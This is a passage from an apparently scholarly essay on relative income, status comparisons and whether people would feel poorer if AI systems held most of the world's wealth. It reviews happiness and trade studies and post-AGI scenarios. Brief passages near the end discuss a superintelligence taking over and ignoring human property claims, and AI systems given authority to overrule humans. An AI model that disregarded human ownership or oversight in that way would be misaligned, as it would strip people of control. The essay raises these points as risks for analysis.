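Areas with high earnings may differ in other ways, and local events can affect earnings and moods at the same time. Luttmer therefore predicted each area's earnings from its mix of industries and occupations and from national pay in those jobs, so that an event such as a local factory closure would not affect the prediction. The survey covered the same people more than once, so Luttmer could also check that the result did not simply come from unhappy people moving to rich areas.

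Other measures of well-being and behaviour suggested that the effect did not arise only because people used the word "happy" differently. The effect was stronger among people who often socialised with their neighbours, as we would expect if they were comparing themselves with the people they met. Luttmer considered the evidence for this interpretation suggestive. Higher local prices are harder to rule out as an explanation than unhappy people moving into the area.

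#### Rank against amount

In *Money and happiness*, Boyce, Brown and Moore (2010) asked whether people care about how much they earn, how far their income is from the average, or how many people they out-earn. They used a long-running British household survey and scored each person's rank as the number of people in a comparison group who earned less, divided by the number of other people in the group. Someone who out-earns 60 of 100 others scores 0.6, and a £2,000 rise that takes them past ten more people raises their score to 0.7. The top earner already scores 1, so a £20,000 rise doesn't change their score.

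Income rank predicted life satisfaction, and once rank was accounted for, neither absolute income nor the group's average income had any effect. People also gave more weight to those ranked above them than to those below. A follow-up note, *Additional analyses*, reached the same conclusion with 86,679 observations after allowing for repeated interviews with the same people.

The study separates rank from income more clearly than Luttmer's, but people's ranks were not randomly assigned. A high rank may also bring practical advantages, such as a better chance of getting a scarce house. Rank within British comparison groups also cannot explain why people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones.

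Adding one very rich AI system to the comparison group would hardly change anyone's rank, but adding many slightly richer than a given person would lower that person's rank. If nine hundred joined, each just ahead of the person who scored 0.6, that person's score would fall to 0.06.

#### Lottery winners next door

The Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postcode at random every week and pays everyone there who bought a ticket. Peter Kuhn and colleagues studied it in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors* (2011). A postcode has about 19 households. In a typical winning postcode, about a third of them had bought tickets and received prizes worth eight months' income on average, while the rest received nothing. One participant also won a new BMW.

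The lottery's winning postcodes were drawn at random, so neither a local boom nor the kind of people who live in rich areas can explain the results. Kuhn and colleagues compared non-participants in winning postcodes with non-participants elsewhere, and found that people who lived next door to winners spent more on cars. Six months after the draw, however, these neighbours were no less happy, and the winners were no happier.

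This study and Luttmer's measure different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A prize is a single windfall that everyone knows came from luck, whereas a higher-earning area has lasting differences in pay. Since even the winners' happiness did not change detectably, this study may also have been too small to find a modest effect on their neighbours. It is good evidence that people imitate their neighbours' spending (keeping up with the Joneses), but weak evidence about whether they suffer from their neighbours' wealth (jealousy).

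#### Learning what colleagues earn

David Card and colleagues ran an experiment at the University of California for *Inequality at Work* (2012). A newspaper had put the salaries of all the university's staff on a website. The researchers told a random selection of employees about the site, which more than doubled the proportion who used it, and later asked all the employees in the study about their jobs.

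Among employees who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had received the message were less satisfied with their pay and jobs, and were more likely to say they planned to look for other work. The message did not affect those above the median. As in the British study, rank mattered more than how far apart salaries were.

Nobody's pay changed, so neither prices nor local amenities can explain the difference. But an employee who is unpleasantly surprised about their salary is not necessarily envious. Low-paid employees might have concluded that their employer was treating them unfairly or that they could earn more elsewhere, and either would be a good reason to look for another job. Employees probably could not conclude anything about their own treatment from an AI system's wealth, unless the system did the same job.

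#### Norway's online tax records

Norway's tax records have long been public, but in 2001 they became easy to search online, so Norwegians could easily see what their friends and neighbours earned. Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the effects in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being* (2020), using surveys from 1985 to 2013. After the change, the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people grew by 29%, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

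Norway's tax records became searchable for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group of Norwegians to use as a comparison. Perez-Truglia instead compared people with better and worse internet access, and checked for the same pattern in Germany, where tax records are private. The gap in well-being between richer and poorer people grew more among Norwegians with better access, while Germany showed no such pattern. A general change in how much money matters to people would be unlikely to produce this result.

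Looking up incomes didn't change them, so the extra gap came from what people knew. Poorer Norwegians may have felt worse because they discovered their rank, or because others discovered it and treated them differently. Either way, the harm depended on how visible incomes were, and Norway could reduce it without redistributing money. In 2014 it began letting people see who had looked up their incomes, and searches fell sharply. Even if humanity's share of resources were tiny, AI systems' wealth might likewise have little effect on people's satisfaction if people rarely encountered it.

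### When richer neighbours help

Other people's wealth can also benefit a person. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists four ways it could affect someone. Richer neighbours may pay for better public goods, but they also push up the cost of living. Their income can indicate what the person will earn in future. The person may also envy them or be glad for them.

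"Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives" uses American Gallup data to relate people's well-being to the incomes of others in their ZIP code and in the wider metropolitan area. Well-being tends to be higher where incomes in the ZIP code are high, and lower where incomes across the metropolitan area are high. A possible reason is that pleasant streets and good schools mainly benefit the people who live near them, while rents may rise across a whole city. This result is compatible with the harm that Luttmer found in large areas, some of which could come from higher prices rather than from relative standing.

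The economist Albert Hirschman compared the effect of others' gains on people's expectations to a traffic jam in a tunnel. When the next lane begins to move, drivers who are still stuck feel better, because they expect to move soon themselves. If their own lane stays blocked, they become angry. In *When Information Dominates Comparison* (2004), Claudia Senik found evidence of the hopeful stage in 1990s Russia, where people were more satisfied when others with similar jobs and qualifications earned more. The economy was unstable, so people could learn something about their own prospects from what others earned.

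How people respond to AI wealth could depend on the same things. If AI wealth paid for hospitals and pensions, or if people expected to receive part of it later, it might raise their satisfaction even as humanity's share fell. As with Hirschman's drivers, that satisfaction would probably not last if the benefits never arrived.

### From neighbours to AI systems

Suppose again that humans become 100 times richer while humanity's share falls to 10%. With Oparina and colleagues' figure of *a* = 0.4 for individuals, the formula gives the following changes in satisfaction, in points out of 10. The last column's benchmark is everything that humans and AI systems own together, which grows 1,000-fold.

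| Degree of positionality (*b*/*a*) | Humans compare themselves only with humans | AI systems' wealth counts too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| 0.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 |

These figures extrapolate a relationship between ordinary incomes far beyond any data, and someone already at 9 out of 10 cannot gain 1.8 points, so the signs are more informative than the sizes. If people compare themselves only with other people, the growth is at worst useless to them, as the Easterlin paradox implies. That is a reason not to sacrifice much for growth, but it is not a reason to preserve humanity's share.

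If AI systems' wealth counts as much as humans' does, satisfaction falls once *b*/*a* is above two-thirds, the same threshold as in Abel's formula. Luttmer's estimate is above that threshold, and Stevenson and Wolfers's conclusions imply a value below it. But in every study described here, the richer party is a person or household in the respondent's own society, usually one the respondent might meet. None of the studies measures how people respond when an outside group gains on their own group as a whole, which is the change share preservation is meant to prevent.

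Satisfaction could still fall in such a future for other reasons. In the table, every human gains in proportion, but inequality could rise in practice, and O'Connor reports that growth is more likely to go with rising happiness when inequality is stable or falling and people continue to trust each other. Easterlin concluded that full employment and safety nets make countries happier. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, wages almost disappear as a share of the economy, and people who had lost their jobs might be unhappy whatever share of resources humanity kept.

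A steady satisfaction score also doesn't show that people have lost nothing they value. Prati and Senik cite research by Benjamin and colleagues (2012) in which people chose the option they expected to make them happier in only about 80% of cases, so they evidently wanted things besides happiness. Life-satisfaction questions also ask people to rate their own lives. Someone could give theirs an 8, as they did before AI systems became rich, and still think it a serious loss that humanity no longer owns most of the world.

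## Evidence on whom people compare themselves with

Luttmer compared people with others in their local area, and Card and colleagues compared university staff with others in the same department. In both studies the researchers chose the reference group. Another approach is to ask people whose incomes they compare with their own. The argument from standing holds only if people compare themselves with AI systems, because an agent outside a person's reference group cannot lower that person's standing by getting richer.

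### Colleagues, friends and family

In 2006 and 2007 the European Social Survey asked workers how important it was to them to compare their income with other people's, and whose income they would most likely compare it with. Clark and Senik (2009), in *Who Compares to Whom?*, analysed the answers of about 19,000 people in 18 countries. On a seven-point scale of importance, a quarter chose the lowest point, "not at all important", and 5% chose the highest, "very important".

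| Most likely comparison | All workers | Workers who called comparison "very important" |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 36% | 50% |
| Friends | 15% | 21% |
| Others | 7% | 17% |
| Family | 6% | 6% |
| Don't compare | 36% | 7% |

About 93% of workers either named colleagues, friends or family, or said they did not compare themselves with anyone. The other 7% chose "others", which could cover anyone from a neighbour to a foreign billionaire. The few workers who cared most about comparison chose it more often. Respondents could name only one group, so someone who mainly compares themselves with colleagues may also notice the very rich.

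Clark and Senik mention similar findings from elsewhere. In a survey of Chinese households, two-thirds of respondents said they mainly compared themselves with people in their own village. In 25 formerly communist countries, doing worse than former classmates or colleagues mattered more to people's well-being than where they placed themselves on the social ladder.

If someone compares themselves only with colleagues, humanity's share of resources doesn't affect their standing as long as they and their colleagues get richer at the same rate.

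Reference groups can change, however. Clark and Senik found that people tend to compare themselves with those they interact with most. People who often meet others socially are more likely to name friends, and people with longer working hours compare themselves more with colleagues. Those who watch more than an hour of television on weekdays compare more in general, especially with "others", so a rival may not need to be someone they have met. (These are correlations, and people who care about other people's money may choose to watch more television.)

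AI systems could therefore enter the reference group as co-workers or through the media. But the survey asked about income, and a program that does a co-worker's job doesn't earn a salary, so its human colleagues could compare their output with the program's but not their pay.

Workers who compared themselves with others the most were about half a point out of 10 less happy than those who did so the least, though this may be because unhappy people compare more. Those who compared themselves with colleagues were happier than those who compared themselves with friends. Clark and Senik suggest that this is because a colleague's pay is some indication of one's own prospects, like the moving lane in Hirschman's tunnel. If AI systems did become part of the reference group, their wealth would rarely be a good sign for people's own prospects.

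### Losing a job to a robot

People compare incomes most at work, where many of them will also compete with AI systems. In 2019, Armin Granulo, Christoph Fuchs and Stefano Puntoni published results from 11 scenario studies and surveys that tested how about 2,000 people in Europe and North America react to such competition.

In the basic design, participants read about a firm that needed to cut costs and could replace its employees with either new employees or robots. The researchers randomly assigned participants to judge the decision as outsiders or to imagine that their own job was at stake (Boston University, *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot*, 2019). Among the outsiders, 67% preferred that the firm bring in humans, compared with only 40% of those imagining the loss of their own job (Reynolds, *People prefer their jobs to be taken by robots, not other workers*, 2019). The researchers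 found the same reversal when they asked how sad, angry or frustrated people would feel.

The Technical University of Munich's *Employees less upset at being replaced by robots than by other people* (2019) reports that people compare themselves less with machines than with other people, so losing a job to a machine threatens their self-worth less. People who had recently become unemployed reacted in the same way.

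This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that AI systems lower people's standing as human rivals do, because the job loss is the same in both cases and only the rival differs. Participants also thought that machines were the greater threat to their long-term prospects, so a robot seemed worse than a human for their future income but better for their self-esteem. The argument from standing works only if AI rivals hurt people's self-esteem as well. Boston University reports that, in participants' own cases, the threat to self-worth outweighed the economic worry.

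The evidence is limited because most participants were imagining the loss, and in 2019 few would have had a fluent conversation with a machine. They compared themselves with robots less than with people, but may still have done so to some extent. The experiments also concerned a person's worth as a worker, and someone who isn't bothered by a robot's skill might still resent it owning the town they live in.

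The outsiders may prefer human replacements because they want as many people as possible to have work, rather than out of loyalty to humanity, since no worker gains a wage when a robot takes the job.

The Technical University of Munich reports that the threat to self-worth was also smaller when the new employee relied on technology such as AI. People can apparently attribute a rival's success to the technology. This may not make a rival's wealth much less threatening, since a neighbour who got rich from owning AI systems can buy the same large house as one who got rich through talent.

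### Threats to human distinctiveness

People may compare humanity with AI even if they do not compare themselves with it. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in this when the program AlphaGo was beating the best human players at the board game Go. People discussing the news often seemed defensive and turned to what AI still could not do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) quotes Monin's guess that "maybe AI is a new reference group". The guess draws on social identity theory, which holds that people define the groups they belong to partly by contrast with other groups.

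Santoro and Monin listed 20 human traits, ten that people thought AI shared, such as using logic and remembering things, and ten that seemed distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher but did not rate the shared traits lower, although the researchers had expected them to.

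The result suggests that news about AI makes people think of humans as a group with something to defend. The argument from standing depends on an attitude like this, because a proportional share belongs to humanity, not to any one person. But the participants defended their group without giving anything up, by putting more weight on the traits in which humans were still ahead. People might respond to AI wealth in the same way, by deciding that money was never what made humans special. If so, they could keep their sense of standing even if humanity's share fell a lot.

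This defence may not last, because AI keeps acquiring traits that once seemed distinctively human, as Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Their participants read about AI before ChatGPT made language models familiar to the public, and Santoro and Monin ask whether people who now use these tools every day still feel threatened.

People can also refuse to credit a rival. *Defending humankind* (2023) finds that people like the same artwork less when it is labeled as AI-made, because they think it less creative. The effect is stronger among people who believe that only humans can be creative. Anderson and colleagues define status as respect that others choose to give. If this attitude extends beyond art, AI systems might therefore get little status from humans even if they owned a great deal.

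How similar a machine is to humans also seems to matter. Dolan (2025), in *Assimilation-induced dehumanization*, a report published by PsyPost, describes experiments in which people who encountered a machine with strong emotional skills saw it as more human, and then saw other people as less human. According to the report, this happened when a dancing robot's abilities were comparable to a person's. When the researchers gave the robot superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, the effect reversed and people seemed more human. An AI system 900 times richer than anyone might likewise seem too different to envy, while one that earned slightly more than its human co-workers might not. The experiments did not test this, since they measured how human people seemed and not how well off participants felt.

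McKee, Bai and Fiske (2023), in *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence*, found in nine studies that people think about AI in social terms. They see systems that operate without human oversight as more competent, and systems whose interests match human interests as warmer. But people can judge an agent's competence without comparing themselves with it, just as an accountant can admire a surgeon's skill without feeling worse at accounting.

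These experiments all concern ability, creativity or human nature. None measures how people react to an AI system's wealth or power, which is the subject of premise 2 of the argument from standing.

### Nations as rivals

Research on trade offers better evidence that people care about a group's relative wealth. In June 1990 the political economist Robert Reich published "Do We Want US to Be Rich or Japan Poor?" in the *Wall Street Journal*. The choice in the title is roughly the one in the two-worlds surveys, but for a country instead of an individual. An Eastern European folk tale illustrates an extreme concern with relative standing. God offers Vladimir anything he wants on condition that his neighbour Ivan gets twice as much, and Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes so that Ivan will lose both.

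Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, retell the story and test a milder version of it. In 2013 they showed 2,350 Americans a trade policy and varied its effect on jobs in each country. Some respondents saw a policy that gained jobs for both countries, while others saw one that gained the United States just as many but cost its trading partner some, leaving America further ahead.

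On average this made no difference to support, which was 2.78 in one version and 2.74 in the other on a four-point scale. But reactions varied with respondents' "social dominance orientation", a general preference for hierarchy over equality. Those above the median liked the policy more when the other country lost jobs, while those below it preferred that both countries gain. The half of Americans who believed that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of another's also preferred that the other country lose. This belief was almost uncorrelated with social dominance orientation, and each had its own effect when Mutz and Kim analysed them together.

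Some of this apparent rivalry may come from a misunderstanding. Respondents thought the United States had gained more when its partner lost jobs, even though the policy gave Americans the same number of jobs either way. If they supported the policy for that reason, they wanted a larger absolute gain and mistakenly thought the partner's loss produced one.

Mutz and Kim also found strong favouritism unrelated to relative standing. Only 22% of respondents supported a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 jobs abroad. Those who opposed it were putting Americans first, as someone might put humans first when deciding who should get a cure. Putting humans first is a reason to want humans to have a lot, but it is a reason to want AI systems to have little only where one side's gain is the other's loss.

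Yeung and Quek, in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, point out that the design mixes two effects. When a trading partner loses jobs, America becomes relatively richer, but people also get hurt. Respondents who disliked the harm may have cancelled out those who liked the relative gain. Yeung and Quek therefore tested the two effects separately in 2018, asking 1,733 Americans to rate their support from 0 to 6. The trading partner was either China or an unnamed country. Half of each group also learned that the effect on the partner would be significantly larger than America's own gain.

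| Policy | Extra information | Support, China | Support, unnamed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries gain | None | 4.40 | 4.89 |
| Both countries gain | The partner gains more | 3.69 | 4.59 |
| America gains, the partner loses | None | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| America gains, the partner loses | The partner's loss exceeds America's gain | 2.82 | 2.58 |

When both sides gained, support for a deal fell if the partner gained more, and it fell more than twice as much when the partner was China as when it was an unnamed country. The drop for the unnamed country was small enough that chance could plausibly explain it. Even when China gained more, average support for the deal stayed above the midpoint of 3, so a typical respondent would still accept the gain despite disliking falling behind.

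When the partner lost, support fell further if the loss was larger, even though a larger loss would have left America further ahead. Respondents who wanted only to maximise their country's share would have become more supportive. This somewhat eases the worry that people who value shares will destroy wealth to raise their own. But the result may not carry over to AI systems, because Yeung and Quek attribute it to concern for the people who would be hurt, and humans might feel no such concern for a program that loses money.

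In other studies too, people's reactions to another country's larger gains depended on which country it was. Yeung and Quek describe an experiment, published in 2002, in which Rousseau asked Americans about an agreement that would bring small gains to the United States and major gains to another country. People were more willing to accept it if the other country was Russia or Canada than if it was China or Japan. In another study, by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro, Americans were keenest to restrict trade when the United States would gain less than a partner that was both rich and an enemy. These results could also reflect fear of what a strong rival could do, which is a concern about security rather than status, as in the debate between Grieco and Powell.

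#### From a nation's share to humanity's

The trade experiments support one part of the argument from standing by showing that some people care how their group does relative to another, even when they personally have nothing at stake. They don't show whether humanity can be such a group. Mutz and Kim note that even meaningless group labels can make people favour their own side, which suggests that the label "human" could too. But they also note that people are less willing to identify with large, impersonal and diverse groups, and humanity is the largest and most diverse human group.

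Rivalry between nations can even lower humanity's share. Suppose two countries own 50 units each and AI systems own nothing. If a country lets AI systems set up firms and keep the profits, its citizens' wealth rises to 80 units and the AI systems acquire 40. If only one country does this, it leads by 80 units to 50, so each country has a reason to do it whatever the other does. If both do it, each has 80 units, and AI systems own 80 of the world's 240. Neither country has gained standing against the other, and humanity's share has fallen from 100% to two-thirds.

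Citizens who cared about humanity's standing would want the two governments to agree not to do this. Those who cared only about their country's standing would be indifferent, because the two countries would be level with each other either way.

The same distinction applies to the wish to stay ahead of China in AI. An American might want this out of national pride or fear of Chinese military power, yet be content for AI systems to own most of the world's resources as long as China did not benefit. A poll about staying ahead of China would measure concern about America's share. It would measure concern about humanity's share only if it included a question about how much respondents would let AI systems own in order to stay ahead.

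### What could bring AI systems into the reference group

This part is conjecture, though the evidence gives some idea of what to look for. For people to compare themselves with AI systems, the systems would probably need to have something that people could compare with their own possessions. At present, a person who envies an AI system's earnings is really envying the company that receives them. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, and they spent money for their own purposes, people could begin to think of them as rich.

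To compare themselves with AIs, people might also have to see them as persons. Some already come close. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) notes that at least some users perceive consciousness in chatbots, whether or not it is there. A user who thinks of a chatbot as a friend may compare themselves with it as they would with other friends. But friends also take pleasure in each other's success, so such friendships might make AI wealth easier to accept.

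People would be more likely to compare themselves with AI systems they met regularly. An AI system that managed a team, attended the same meetings and received its own budget would resemble the colleagues whom European workers named most often, unlike one that owned mines on another continent. This matters for humanity's share because most AI wealth might belong to systems that hardly anyone meets. People could then resent the few systems they worked with while being unaware of the many that held most of the wealth.

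Open competition might have the strongest effect. A family that loses a house to an AI bidder, or a politician who loses an election to an AI candidate, has a particular winner to resent and also suffers a practical loss unrelated to rank. If governments reserved land and public office for humans, AI systems could own any amount of other resources without publicly defeating anyone.

#### A survey that would test the premise

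Researchers could slightly change the existing surveys to test whether AI wealth lowers people's sense of standing. Each respondent would read about a future in which they and everyone they know are 100 times richer than today. The description would hold prices fixed and guarantee everyone's safety, housing and political rights, so that fear of being outbid or attacked could not explain the answers. The researchers would then randomly vary the description of a further 900 units of wealth.

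| What the description says about the 900 units | What a lower rating than in the first version would suggest |
|---|---|
| They do not exist | (Baseline) |
| They exist, but nobody owns or uses them | Regret about what humans could have done with them |
| AI systems own them | That regret, plus any dislike of AI systems being richer |
| A few people own them through AI companies | Dislike of inequality among humans |
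| The citizens of a rival country own them | National rivalry |

The difference between the second and third versions would be the best measure of whether AI systems are in people's reference group. Respondents should rate both their own lives and the state of humanity, because someone might feel no personal envy and still think humanity had lost standing. Repeating the survey with AI systems that own property, hold office or work alongside the respondent would show whether any of these changes the results.

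A follow-up question could measure the loss. Respondents would choose between a world where humans own 100 units and AI systems own nothing, and a world where AI systems own 900 units and humans own more than 100. In Abel's formula, with humanity's share as the measure of standing, someone who would accept the second world only if humans owned at least 200 units puts a weight of about 0.29 on share. Someone with the break-even weight of two-thirds would require about 610 units. Someone who would accept it if humans owned 101 units puts almost no weight on share.

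The answers would still be hypothetical, and few people have a settled view about a world so unfamiliar. Zizzo and Oswald's money-burning experiment could be adapted to test this with real money, by making some of the players AI systems and letting participants pay to destroy either a person's winnings or a machine's. If participants burned only other people's money, that would suggest they did not see machines as rivals. It would be hard to convince them that the AI system really kept its winnings, and if they doubted it, they would think they were burning the researchers' money.

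## Scenarios of wealth and rank after advanced AI

Nobody has yet lived in a world where AI systems do nearly all the work, so writers on the subject reason from scenarios. Their conclusions depend on whether property rights survive, how fast the economy grows and who controls the AI systems. Most of these writers worry that some people will fall far behind others. They treat AI systems mainly as something people own.

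### Abundance and the motive to fight

Drexler claims in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that vast growth weakens the motive to fight over shares, but this does not follow from the larger total alone. Drexler values resources by their logarithm, so every doubling is worth the same, and a share of 90% is worth ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 more than a share of 50% whether the total is 1 or 1,000. Drexler concedes in a footnote that the formula does not capture that most people would care far more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

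The argument works better if fighting puts the growth at risk, as Drexler also suggests. Suppose two parties each hold half of today's resources. They can share the coming growth equally, or one can try to take 90% of the enlarged total. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and both keep what they have now. Sharing a 1,000-fold expansion is worth ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 to each party. A successful grab adds ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59, for a total of 7.50, so the attempt makes sense only if its chance of success is above 6.91/7.50, or 92%. If the economy will grow by only 50%, the threshold falls to 41%.

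Positional values weaken this effect. In the logarithm of Abel's formula, growth is worth only (1 − γ) times as much, where γ is the weight on share, but the larger share is still worth 0.59. The table gives the chance of success needed to justify a grab.

| Weight on share (γ) | Growth of 50% | Growth of 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 54% |
| 1 | Any chance | Any chance |

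The prospect of vast growth therefore restrains people who care moderately about their share almost as well as people who don't care about it at all. It can't restrain anyone who cares only about their share, because they would lose nothing if the growth never happened.

The order of events also matters, because Drexler has in mind a single decision, made before the expansion, about a future that both sides can foresee. Once the growth has safely happened, the extra 0.59 is as tempting as before. Drexler also assumes that well-defended parties can be safe from much richer ones, and acknowledges that this needs further investigation. The limits on some wants also support the argument, as does the growing importance of information, which any number of people can use at once, among the things people value.

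### Growth with fixed ranks

Suppose three families have 1, 10 and 100 units of wealth, and all of them become 1,000 times richer. The poorest family ends up with 1,000 units, ten times what the richest had before, but it is still the poorest of the three, and its wealth relative to theirs is unchanged.

The poorest family may still have lost the chance to move up. Suppose two families compete, and in each generation either is equally likely to come out ahead. Over many generations, each is ahead about half the time. If their ranks then freeze, one family stays ahead forever. The total amount of standing is the same as before, because there is still one family ahead and one behind, but the same family now gets all of it.

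### The "permanent underclass"

The fear of such a freeze has spread in Silicon Valley as the idea of a "permanent underclass". People who believe this think the next few years are their last chance to get rich, because afterwards only those who already own capital will be able to gain more. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026) traces the idea to articles by several writers, including Rudolf Laine and the co-authors Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel.

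Laine argues that money is hard to turn into results today because talented people are scarce and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own projects than about a salary. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, yet the rocket company he founded that year fell far behind SpaceX, which Laine says had less money for most of its history. AI removes this obstacle because anyone who can pay for the computing power can run copies of the best system. Money then buys results, and people without it can no longer get ahead through exceptional work. They also lose leverage over governments, which have invested in education and tolerated strikes partly because they needed workers.

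If the wealth of American billionaires grew about 70,000-fold, 1% of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000, so material poverty is not Laine's main worry. Laine later clarified that the main concern was that society would have less reason to care about people and that the groups now in power would become harder to dislodge, rather than inequality among humans. Both could happen even if humans owned everything, because the data centres that replaced the workers would have human owners. Preserving humanity's share of resources would therefore not restore the workers' leverage.

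Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* compares ways for citizens to control capital once AI can do most human work. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on citizens' behalf, so it can influence companies as a shareholder as well as through legislation. If citizens own the shares themselves, they can vote and collect dividends without relying on the state, even if the company moves abroad. Either arrangement could give citizens more control, depending on how it is run. For example, a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might achieve more than millions of scattered shareholders.

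Trammell and Patel's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* deals more directly with inequality. They argue that early investment choices could lock in who is rich, and that great inequality would be hard to justify even if everyone lived well. They therefore call for heavy taxes on wealth. *Dos Capital*, a critique of the essay, objects to its assumptions that humans stay in control, that governments redistribute little, and that everyone respects property rights indefinitely, even over galaxies. It describes the last assumption as especially odd because the essay also calls for governments to tax wealth aggressively.

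#### Would a moon be enough?

Alexander thinks a few oligarchs are unlikely to own the future, because most of the possibilities are either extinction or abundance for everyone. Even if they did, Alexander argues, ordinary people would be fine, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to people who have less. At worst, in Alexander's view, an ordinary person would then own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

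*If the stars were given out today* describes dividing the reachable universe in proportion to people's present wealth, using estimates of 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. If the world's wealth is about $500 trillion, each dollar would bring its owner about 4 million stars. A founder with $10 billion would get 40 quadrillion stars, and a tenth of those would be enough to give everyone alive today half a million.

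This is a good answer to the fear of poverty, provided that the rich keep their promises and nobody stops them. It is a weaker answer to the desire for standing, because someone with half a million stars could still mind that a neighbour had a billion. Alexander replies, in part, that it would be a waste to spend such important years trying to end up with a slightly bigger moon than everyone else's.

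Alexander recommends seeking fame instead. If humanity fills millions of galaxies, huge numbers of historians will study the few people who lived at the start, and may remember even their small good deeds. St Veronica, who in Christian tradition gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face, is far better known than the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem at the time. Posthumous fame is also a form of status, but it depends on the size of the audience rather than on anyone's share of resources. Many people could have it at once, though those born a million years later would find it harder to get.

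#### Property without protection

Owning a galaxy means little unless someone enforces the claim. *Dos Capital* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who compares human property claims over a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea. The Aztecs owned a great deal of gold, which only made them a more attractive target for the Spanish. Even an AI that cared about humanity might see no reason to preserve whatever division of wealth existed when it took over.

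Property rights could survive the arrival of advanced AI. Companies currently try to train AI systems to follow written rules, which include obeying the law. If that training works and keeps working as the systems become superintelligent, today's laws could carry over into the new economy simply because nobody has changed them. Superintelligent AI systems might also respect each other's property to avoid constant fighting, but they could do that without respecting the property of humans.

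If property rights fail, the comparison between the moon owner and the galaxy owner no longer matters. Humans would keep whatever AI systems let them have, which would depend on those systems' goals and power, regardless of how much people valued being ahead of each other.

### How *AI 2040* would divide space

The most detailed of these scenarios, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, assumes that alignment succeeds. Released in July 2026, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the meantime, they use AI systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans to work on alignment and much else.

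According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The average person's real wealth rises about 200-fold during the decade. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* describes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

An equal dividend narrows the income ratios between people but leaves their ranks unchanged. If one person has a private income of $50,000 and another has $5 million, the second has 100 times as much. After each receives a dividend of $1.6 million, the second has only four times as much but still ranks higher. People who care about ratios would welcome this, while those who care only about rank would gain nothing.

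Countries in the scenario also care about their relative shares because they fear each other. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would pull ahead by a factor of about nine in a decade and could easily crush China. The countries therefore agree to limit AI-driven growth to special economic zones that everyone can inspect. States in Powell's model likewise protect their relative position out of fear, even though they care only about absolute welfare.

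Around 2040, once AI systems are reliably aligned, humans give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Presidents and other leaders still decide ordinary policy. Humans could therefore own everything while AI systems had the power to overrule them on the use of force. A measure of humanity's share that counted only property would not reflect this transfer of power.

#### Tickets to the galaxies

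*AI 2040* discusses the division of space only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander explains that the team worried that describing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In the epilogue, people receive claims to space resources that they can trade for things on Earth. Some sell, and the people who were rich before advanced AI buy up much of space, though everyone is still rich by 2026 standards.

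A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement estimated that each ticket would be worth about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and doubted that Earth had enough money to buy more than a small minority of them. A rough calculation supports this. If the world's wealth rose 200-fold from $500 trillion and buyers spent all of it on half the tickets, they could pay an average of about $25 million per ticket. Each seller would receive less than 16 years of the 2035 dividend for a couple of galaxies.

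*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, predicts that more people would sell. It compares the plan to the privatisation of Russian state companies after the Soviet collapse, when ordinary people received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. Many of those Russians badly needed cash. People with an annual dividend of $1.6 million could afford to wait, but they might still sell cheaply if they didn't know what a distant galaxy was worth.

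Other possible rules in the supplement would make people wait before selling, give some resources to those who behaved altruistically, or have governments release only 10% of space at first, another 10% after a century and another 10% after a millennium. A team member wrote in the comments that people should in practice leave most of these questions to aligned AI systems, and that the epilogue gives concrete details to illustrate possible answers.

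#### Guarding the boundaries

Owners of distant galaxies would need protection from theft, and news of a theft could take millions of years to reach anyone who might punish it. The supplement therefore suggests that every probe sent to another star carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" that stops its colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The nightwatchman would always be more powerful than the colony it guarded, and would also prevent anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on a huge scale. The colonists could otherwise govern themselves.

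If this worked, a colony would no longer need a large share of resources to be safe from richer neighbours. That is the defensive stability Drexler hopes for. But the nightwatchman would also protect whatever division of property existed when the probes left. Forethought acknowledges that the plan would lock in a set of rules and could make a bad rule very hard to change. It would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

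### Lifespans and the scramble for a place

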